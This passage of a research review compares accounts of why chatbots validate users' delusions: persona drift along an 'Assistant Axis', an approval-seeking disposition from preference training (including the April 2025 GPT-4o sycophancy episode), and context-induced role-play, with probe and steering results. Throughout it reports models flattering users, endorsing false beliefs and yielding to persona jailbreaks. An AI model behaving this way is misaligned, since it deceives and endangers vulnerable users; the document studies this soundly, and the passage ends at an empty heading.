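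Capping had to cover several layers to be effective. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 for Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 for Llama. The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell the model to be someone who would willingly comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best settings cut that rate by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic summarized the cut as roughly 50%. Even with a 60% cut, about a quarter to a third of the prompts would still have worked.

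That percentage applies to prompts that openly assign a character. For delusions, the evidence that capping helps comes from the replayed conversation. Even if capping helps, that doesn't by itself show what caused the original behavior.

### The missing sycophancy reading

In the case studies, Lu and colleagues plotted projections onto the Assistant Axis, not onto a sycophancy vector. They judged Qwen's replies sycophantic by reading them, and that description is fair. The falling curve shows the model becoming less like its default self while its text became more flattering. It is unknown whether its projection onto a sycophancy vector also rose over those turns or was high from the start.

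The curve also does not show which character replaced the Assistant. For that reason, *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, supplements the axis with the 275 role vectors and 240 trait vectors that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen 3 32B. It first removes the part of each vector that lies along the Assistant Axis. The same method could show whether Qwen was moving towards a mystic, a confidant or something else in the conversation about sentience.

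*Many Are My Names* found that some internal features connected with storytelling shift a model along a similar axis, in the same direction as features active in role-play. A low reading could therefore partly mean that the model has started telling a story, and it may not have been moving towards a character at all.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tracked both Assistant Axis and sycophancy readings through a delusional conversation. An exploratory blog post, *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, comes fairly close. It tracked trait vectors turn by turn in Qwen3-14B while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a user who became steadily more cheerful, cynical, depressed or sadistic. The model's activations tended to move towards the user's tone, but when the user was depressed, they mostly moved towards a caring tone. The post covered only two conversations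 for each trait and starting topic, included no deluded users, and did not measure the Assistant Axis.

The tools for a study combining sycophancy and persona directions already exist. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) computes a sycophancy direction from labelled points in conversations and can project each token's activation onto it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses the Assistant Axis method to build axes for harmful behavior from sycophantic and deceptive personas, with a default assistant as the reference point. A combined study would still need to apply both methods to the same delusional transcripts.

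### One case, simulated users and older models

The conversation about sentience is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate a pattern they had already found. They don't report how often Qwen validated the user's theory across repeated runs, with or without capping. The 100 conversations of each kind show that the reading typically falls on some subjects, and the two-turn experiment shows that harm is more likely when the reading is low. Neither measures how often the model validates a delusion when the reading falls.

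Other researchers have created material that could supply it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated users with different levels of distress, with and without delusional beliefs. Two of its authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked a sample of the messages. Projecting conversations like these onto the Assistant Axis would show whether a delusion lowers the reading more than distress alone. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man whose suspicions about technology grow into psychosis. The fixed script puts every model under the same pressure, but the user can't react to what the model writes. The replays with capping have the same weakness.

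A harder problem is that the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations probably aren't fully realistic. They told the model playing the user that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", so the user was not a neutral partner.

Two language models talking to each other may also drift in ways that a person and a model would not. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other for 20 turns and tracked the meaning of their replies. Copies of the same model settled into a region of meaning particular to that model, while different models pulled each other away from their usual regions, some much more strongly than others. The paper also cites an Anthropic report that over 90% of free conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then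 to symbolic communication. If the models playing users have similar tendencies, some of the drift in conversations about AI consciousness could come from them. The pattern held with three different models playing the user, so one model's quirks are unlikely to explain it, but a tendency shared by all three could.

Some of the flattery in real chat logs is much like Qwen's, but some is different. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, one chatbot told a user that an architectural idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". An overenthusiastic consultant could say the same, and *consultant* is one of the roles closest to the Assistant. Technical questions also tend to keep the Assistant reading high. Persona drift may therefore explain spirals about awakened machines better than spirals that began with physics or business plans, as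 several reported cases did.

The three chatbots are open models from 2024 and 2025, and none was a frontier model. The researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so none of the three reasoned at length before answering. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations for persona drift after long coding sessions, mainly by having another model judge the text. Some models drifted strongly and others hardly at all, and both groups included reasoning models. Reasoning models can therefore also drift in their text, although this doesn't show that their activations move along an Assistant Axis. Because some models drifted after long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* also limits Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in its persona, which they tested for at most 15 turns.

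### What the account predicts

If the model drifts out of its assistant persona, its first reply should score close to its default responses on the Assistant Axis. The score should fall before or when the model begins to validate the delusion, stay low while it does so, and rise again if the model returns to hedging. The model should rarely validate a delusion while the score is still high, and many such replies would be strong evidence against this view.

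The prediction for a sycophancy vector is less specific, because a model that leaves the Assistant persona can become many different characters. In the first reply, the sycophancy reading should be close to its level in the same model's honest answers. It should then rise as the Assistant Axis reading falls, at least when the new character is a flatterer, and capping should bring it back down. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) instead treats the default assistant as sycophantic and steers models away from it to make them agree less. If that is right, the sycophancy reading should already be high in the first reply, and leaving the assistant persona could just as easily lower it.

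## The view that the model has a constant disposition to seek approval

On this view, a chatbot can validate a delusion without leaving its assistant persona, because training has made that persona inclined to agree with users.

### How preference training rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in short conversations. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it and less when the user said they disliked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

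The researchers tested whether human raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression predicted the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

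The preference model used to train Claude 2, which learned from such choices, was more likely to favor sycophantic replies. Given a user's misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. A user's pages of plausible-looking physics are probably closer to these hard cases than a simple factual error is.

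Training against these scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but picking the highest-scoring of several replies made other kinds less common. The mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues helps to explain why. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of a reply *y* after training is

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

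where P₀ is its probability before training, *r* is the learned reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

In the simplest case, all agreeing replies to a prompt earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). If the gap is 1, training raises agreement to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the gap is −1, training with β = 1 lowers agreement to 8%.

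Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake over replies that correct it. They wrote prompts containing factual mistakes, generated 64 replies of each kind, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting high-scoring replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A disposition produced by this kind of training could therefore be constant over time but vary a lot by subject. The prompts came from factual quizzes, so the share of prompts on which agreement scores higher could be quite different for delusional claims.

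Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users are in that position when they rate replies to their own messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with these ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

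OpenAI thinks that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

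This episode fits the account well, since retraining changed how the default assistant treated users in general, without anyone prompting it to adopt another character. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update was also live for only a few days, so it can't by itself explain delusions that developed over weeks. The ordinary GPT-4o may have had a milder form of sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had been discussing for that model for some time.

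### A growing delusion with an unchanging chatbot

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot's tendency to agree is fixed, so the spiral has to come from the exchange itself. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is the true answer in the simulation, or dangerous. She starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
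2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. With a fixed probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, making whichever claim will most strengthen her belief in what she just said, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random.
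4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

A reply that supports the false answer multiplies her odds on that answer by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. One such reply takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second takes her to 69%. She passes 99% after 12 more replies for the false answer than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Each supporting reply also makes her more likely to state the false belief next time, which gives the chatbot another chance to confirm it.

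When she voices the false belief, the reply supports it with probability π + (1 − π) × 2/5. This is 46% if π is 0.1 and 70% if π is 0.5, and it exceeds 50% when π is above 1/6. Above that rate, a user who keeps voicing the false belief will on average become surer of it. At lower rates the evidence tends to weaken her belief, so a spiral requires an unlucky run of replies.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also tested a chatbot that could select evidence but not invent it, and a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often.

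| Chatbot | User | Users who reached 99% confidence in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Unsuspecting | Almost none at π = 0, clearly more at 0.1, half at π = 1 |
| Reports only true evidence | Unsuspecting | Fewer, but the share rises with π and is clearly raised from 0.1 |
| May invent evidence | Suspicious | Far fewer; clearly raised from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining as sycophancy becomes easier to detect |
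| Reports only true evidence | Suspicious | Fewer than with an unsuspecting user, but clearly raised from 0.2 |

At every rate above zero, the unsuspecting user spiraled less often with a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, than with the sycophantic one. False information was therefore only part of the cause.

A user's delusion can therefore grow even if the chatbot doesn't change and isn't trying to convince the user of anything. This can happen at realistic rates of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier models in 2025 were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, although that estimate comes from a question-answering test and may not apply to long personal conversations.

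The simulation assumes a fixed rate, so it can show that a fixed rate is enough to produce a spiral, but not that real chatbots' rates are fixed. Its chatbot also only supplies evidence for one of two answers, whereas chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied embellished users' ideas and made claims about their own sentience.

### Approval as part of the assistant persona

If the assistant persona seeks approval, pushing a model towards that persona should make the model more eager to please. Models that had not yet been post-trained called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often when Lu and colleagues steered them towards the Assistant end, which gives this idea some support.

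Under the same steering, Gemma 2 27B described itself less often with words like *anxious*, *impatient* and *stubborn*, and Llama 3.1 70B with words like *creative*, *curious* and *open-minded*. The models must have learned in pre-training to associate the direction with agreeableness, so preference training may have strengthened a pleasant character that they could already play.

Kindness differs from sycophancy, since a kind person might tell a friend to get some sleep and see a doctor. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested how closely the two are related. They had 13 open models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 opinions, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?" Each model also filled in a personality questionnaire as each character, with items on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In nine of the models, the more agreeable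 characters were significantly more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B.

The researchers also gave the models the same opinions without assigning a character. The table shows five of the 13 models, scored from 0 (always disagrees with the user) to 1 (always agrees).

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness and sycophancy | Sycophancy of the default assistant | Average sycophancy of the characters |
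|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

In the same nine models that showed the positive correlation, the default assistant was more sycophantic than the average character. This is some evidence against the persona-drift account, because it suggests that leaving the assistant persona usually makes a model less likely to agree. However, a character with firm opinions has a reason to disagree with the user, which an awakened machine talking to its discoverer lacks. The models were also small (at most 20 billion parameters) and answered single messages about matters of opinion.

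Qwen 3 32B, which validated the user's theory of AI sentience in Lu and colleagues' case study, is also sycophantic from the first message. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, it chose the answer that matched a user's stated philosophical view 84% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Adding the Assistant Axis to the activations lowered agreement in both models. This result could support or weaken the view that the model has a constant disposition to seek approval, because the paper doesn't state which end of the axis the models were steered towards.

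*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) provides better evidence that a warm manner can cause sycophancy. Researchers trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, and the effect was largest when users expressed sadness. The warmer versions and the originals refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a test for compliance with harmful requests would have missed the change. Training some of the models to be colder did not make them less accurate.

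### Deference without an audience

Itai Shapira, who led the mathematical analysis of reward gaps, has since argued that "approval" may be the wrong word. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, but far more often when it came from a seemingly credible source, such as an expert or a reference work.

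In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases, whereas a model trying to please the user should have been swayed less when the user would never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. Consistent with this, Opus 5 adopted the user's position much less often than Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a reliable source much less often (27% against 98%).

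This weakens the idea that models calculate how to win approval, at least on factual questions. It is weaker evidence against a constant disposition, because a habit that raters once rewarded could persist when nobody is there to reward it. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so they do seem to give users' claims some extra weight. And a quiz can't show how a model treats a frightened user, whose feelings might affect its reply more than a wrong answer about chemistry would.

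### Hedging first and giving way later

In the conversation about AI sentience, Qwen began by hedging and ended by calling the user a pioneer. If the model were always inclined to please, we might expect it to flatter from the start. One reply is that at first there was little to agree with. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a stance the user has conveyed, and a user may convey a stance gradually over many turns. A balanced answer may please a user who is merely curious whether a machine is conscious.

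Another possibility is that the user pressed harder as the conversation went on. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to describe this. It measures a model's *lead*, which is how much more probability the model assigns to its own answer than to the one the user suggests, on a logarithmic scale. The *push* is how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

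Within each model, "I think the answer is X" shifted the output toward X by an amount that varied by at most a factor of two or three between questions. The original answer's lead varied much more, so whether the suggestion changed the answer depended mostly on the size of that lead.

As an invented example of what this could mean over several turns, suppose a model chooses between hedging about a belief and endorsing it. Hedging starts with a lead of 4, and the lead shrinks by 1 with every message.

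| Messages of pressure | Lead for hedging | Probability of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −2 | 12% |

The model's response to pressure is the same throughout, but a reader would see several cautious replies followed by a fairly sudden switch to agreement. The example assumes that the effects of repeated pushes add up, which Yao and colleagues did not test because their conversations had only two user messages.

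Even those short exchanges were less orderly than the example. When the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had already given the right one, several post-trained models abandoned their most confident answers nearly as readily as their least confident ones. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most confident answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct abandoned only about a quarter of them. A model like OLMo-2 would probably give in at the first objection, so gradually mounting pressure is a better explanation for models that are still less likely to abandon answers they are confident in.

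The same study traces this weakness to post-training. When the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version abandoned its answer more often than the model it came from. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after training on example dialogues, and preference training then reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

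Appealing to rising pressure also makes the account hard to refute, since some pattern of pressure could explain almost any conversation. A fair test would keep the pressure equal, for example by sending a user's fiftieth message to the same model as the first message of a new conversation. If the model resists the message there but endorses it after fifty turns, a fixed response to that message can't be the whole explanation. Nicholls and colleagues' replays provide some evidence of this, because three of their five models responded less safely as they received more of the earlier dialogue. The account can explain this result only if the earlier dialogue itself adds pressure.

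Activation capping poses a further problem for this view. When capping kept Qwen close to its assistant persona in a replayed conversation, the model stopped endorsing the user's theory. If the assistant persona were the source of the flattery, capping should have done little to reduce it. But this was only one conversation, and capping might also have reduced sycophancy directly.

### The expected readings

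If the model has a constant disposition to seek approval, and the user's first message contains something to agree with, the sycophancy reading should be high from the first reply, well above the same model's reading when it is prompted to be honest. It should then stay fairly level while the user's pressure is steady, rise if the user presses harder, and drop as soon as the user asks something neutral. Sycophancy may have several directions, so these predictions assume that the vector captures the relevant kind.

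A low first reading would not refute the account, however, because an average over a reply's tokens partly reflects its wording. A hedged reply could score low even if the model was already prone to give in to the user. A reading taken at the end of the user's message, before the model replies, would avoid this problem.

If this view is right, the Assistant Axis reading should stay close to its default level, even in replies that endorse a delusion. The reading may change with the subject of the conversation, but among replies to equally insistent messages, those with a low reading should be no more likely to validate the delusion than the others. If most characters are less sycophantic than the assistant, as in nine of Shah and colleagues' models, low readings should occur more often with disagreement.

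## The view that the conversation gives the model a role to play

A chatbot may endorse a delusion because agreeing is the most natural continuation of what both sides have already written. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls chatbots "improv machines" for this reason. She reviewed the chat history of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto who came to believe he had found a formula that could take down the internet. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a 2025 New York Times article syndicated in DT Next, reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. In Toner's view, the conversation had by then become a story about a world-changing discovery, and advice to get some sleep would not have fit that story.

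The reporters also gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. But when Brooks described the theory to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that the theory was true at close to 0%. This suggests that the earlier exchanges mattered, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because Brooks's summary differed from the messages in the transcript. All three chatbots could also share a tendency to please.

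The strongest evidence from inside a model comes from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who examined whether a preceding conversation changes how a model represents true and false answers. They did not measure sycophancy or distance from the assistant persona.

### A direction for factuality

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, so "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Some were generic questions about basic science and the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

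Their factuality probe is a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the answer word. They ran Gemma on each question with both answers, so the probe could also score the answer Gemma would not have given. They fitted the regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

Their first attempt failed a test in which the user announced, in a short script, that it was "opposite day". The model played along, for example by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica, and after three exchanges false answers scored higher than true ones. The regression may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day versions of the questions included, still labelled by what is actually true, and used this more robust direction for the main experiments.

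To summarise the readings, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here *q* is a question, *a*⁺ its true answer and *a*⁻ its false one. The score φ is the log-odds that the regression gives to an answer being true, so zero means 50%. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when the two sides have swapped. For the question about qualia, the researchers count "No" as the true answer. With invented scores, the calculation could look like this:

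| Point in the conversation | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 3 | −2 | 3 − (−2) = 5 |
| At the end | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 − (−0.5) = −2 |

At the end, the regression gives "No" an 8% chance of being true and "Yes" 38%, so both are rated probably false. The margin between them reflects only that "Yes" has overtaken "No", not the general fall. Unlike a single projection, the margin doesn't change when something, perhaps a change of subject, moves both answers by the same amount.

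### What flipped and what stayed

The main experiments used two conversations. In one, from an earlier published study, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma had not written the chatbot's side of either conversation, but the researchers replayed the transcripts as though it had, and tested Gemma at successive points.

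In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed positive and roughly level, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. Gemma's answers also changed, and the table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
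| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma's 0% accuracy on balanced questions about chakras means that it consistently took the false side. Its 36.4% accuracy on consciousness means that its answers were mixed. Many people would also dispute the answer key for consciousness, and the researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

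A general loss of accuracy can't explain this pattern, since Gemma retained its basic science knowledge. The flip also appeared at every later layer once factuality became readable. The topic questions again often came out reversed under contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction without labelled answers. But that method was less reliable overall and often failed even on generic questions after a conversation.

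The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as they could. The readings changed in much the same way as in the replay, so the flip doesn't depend on whether Gemma chose the words.

In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The reading swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. If the arguments had been gradually persuading the model, its reading should have settled on one side or drifted towards the middle.

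Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for questions on that topic hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved its readings somewhat more. False statements in the model's earlier replies are therefore not enough to cause a large shift. It seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as a character or telling a story about one. But the stories also lacked a user who repeatedly engaged with the claims, which may have contributed to the difference.

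The smaller 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it is worse at using long contexts. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions correctly only 52.2% of the time with no conversation, so there was no sound baseline for the main test.

### Playing a part or changing a belief

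Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play. They borrow the idea from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), whose lead author, Murray Shanahan, also worked on the Gemma study. That paper distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. It argues that with a dialogue agent, "it is role-play all the way down," so although a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, it is a mistake to ascribe them to the chatbot itself.

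The disagreement with those who say the model's beliefs change is partly about what "belief" means. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief by what a model says and does, and a belief shift as any change in these after more context. By that definition, Gemma changed its beliefs about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues mean a lasting change in what the model takes to be true. A reading that reverses whenever the model changes sides is poor evidence of such a change.

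Other experiments support the distinction but make the flips harder to explain. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B detailed prompts to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The model took on the identity in every test. But for all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, scored only slightly higher than false claims that the character would have rejected. The accepted claims still scored on the false side.

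In Sturgeon and colleagues' main test, the claims appeared in the user's message, whereas Gemma's answers appeared in its own reply. That placement probably doesn't explain the different results, because moving the claims into the model's reply had little effect. A long conversation may lead a model to adopt a role more fully than a single prompt does. The topics could also matter, since a question about the model's own consciousness has a less settled answer than one about physics.

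The direction itself may also be at fault. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, then placed both a true and a false answer after the same character prompt. They trained a probe partly on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, much as Lampinen and colleagues had used opposite day. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe still usually ranked true answers above false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation).

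One of these characters, a life coach who teaches that thoughts shape reality, is fairly close to the speaker in the chakra conversation. The probe's AUROC for this character was 0.84, so this same model can play a mystic while its activations still differ between true and false statements. Either that difference disappears over a longer conversation, or it survives along a direction that Lampinen and colleagues did not find. The study by von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, so it can't show which is right.

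If the distinction holds, a chatbot could endorse a delusion while still carrying information that the delusion is false. This would fit the role-play view well and explain how a model can return to accurate answers without learning anything new.

### How a role differs from persona drift

Persona drift moves a model away from the assistant persona, but a conversation can also give the model an assistant's role to play. Brooks's chatbot, which he named Lawrence after an imaginary British butler, drafted his emails, wrote computer programs and business plans, and linked to equipment he could buy. Most of this is ordinary assistant work. The problem was the false premise that his mathematics was sound. A supportive assistant that accepts this premise could stay near the default end of the Assistant Axis while making the delusion worse.

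After the consciousness conversation, Gemma answered 86.7% of the questions about its own identity correctly, almost as many as before, although its answers about consciousness had changed a great deal. After the chakra conversation, it answered only 63.3% correctly, which looks more like a departure from the assistant persona. However, a character who is a conscious language model would also answer "Yes" to "Are you a large language model?", so a high score doesn't prove that the assistant persona remained.

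The two accounts also differ on what keeps the validation going. If the model has drifted from its assistant persona, restoring that persona should help even if the transcript stays the same. If the transcript gives the model a role to play, restoring the persona may help less, because the model will still read fifty turns in which it apparently confirmed the user's theory. In Lu and colleagues' capping experiment, the capped model stopped endorsing the theory, which favours persona drift. But capping applied throughout the replay and made the model's earlier replies more measured too, so the experiment changed both the persona and the transcript.

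### When a direction changes its meaning

The flips are a problem for every reading in this field, including those that seem to support role-play. If a direction fitted on short prompts stops separating the same things later in a conversation, a curve plotted over fifty turns may not measure the same property throughout.

In the earlier invented example, honest answers averaged 3.2 on the sycophancy vector and flattering answers averaged 8.2, so the tenth reply's score of 6.8 looked fairly sycophantic. That reading would be wrong if, at turn 10, an honest reply would score 7 and a flattering one 12, because 6.8 would then be about what an honest reply scores. If honest replies scored 8 and flattering ones 5, a rising curve could even mean that the model was becoming less sycophantic. To check, a researcher could insert an honest reply and a flattering reply at turn 10 and compare their scores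 on the vector. Lampinen and colleagues did this with "Yes" and "No".

Nobody has yet shown that a sycophancy vector reverses in this way, but trait vectors do vary with the role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while models played other characters. These vectors differed consistently from those for the default assistant, and the differences affected both steering and probe performance. A vector fitted on the assistant could therefore become less reliable when the model leaves that persona.

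The relations between directions can also change with the persona. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction in Llama 3.1 8B separately for each persona, then compared where 9,493 common words fell on the two. Without a persona, the correlation between the two placements was 0.02. When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side (a correlation of 0.75), and when it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, words on the conservative side did (0.79). The angle between a sycophancy vector and the Assistant Axis might likewise depend on the role the model is playing, so an angle measured on short prompts may not hold later in a conversation.

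Kozlowski and colleagues also trained truth probes without any persona and then kept them fixed. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts, with one partial exception, but on politically disputed claims their outputs shifted towards the persona's side. This resembles the split between generic and topical questions in Gemma. It also makes checking a direction on neutral questions late in a conversation an unreliable safeguard, because the direction could pass even if it had failed on the delusion itself.

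A reversed probe reading is not enough to show that a model has taken on a role, because probes can fail for unrelated reasons. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated versions almost perfectly backwards, though probes at middle layers worked. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context with no bearing on a sentence's truth could noticeably change a probe's reading of that sentence.

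A probe may also have learned something that accompanied the intended property in its training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer in square brackets, then compared probe scores for a correct sum in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to give the incorrect sum a higher truthfulness score, apparently because it followed the instruction.

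Steering can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the last token before Gemma answered, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no prior conversation, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect kept roughly the same sign before and after the conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another, so a developer who wanted to use it to reduce validation would have to test it on similar conversations to those where they planned to use it.

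### How far the Gemma results reach

The researchers had to write new topical questions for every conversation, so they tested only a few conversations. They chose dramatic ones, some of them written by another language model. None was a real user's delusional spiral, although the conversation about consciousness is similar in subject to some reported cases.

The researchers also took the factuality readings after supplying the answer themselves. The readings show how Gemma represented a "Yes" or "No" it had been given, but they can't show that this representation would have caused Gemma to choose that answer. The steering experiment can't show this either, because it used a different direction at a different token. Asking the question might itself have changed the role, since a sudden quiz about chakras is unusual in a spiritual conversation.

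Researchers don't yet know how the transcript changes the activations. "Role-play" describes the pattern well, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that selects a role or explain why one model takes on a role that another doesn't. A defender of the context-role account could reply that the models that resisted the delusional dialogue in Nicholls and colleagues' replays were playing the role of an assistant correcting its own mistake. But if any response can count as a role, the account fits every possible result, so a useful test has to specify the expected role in advance.

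### What the account predicts

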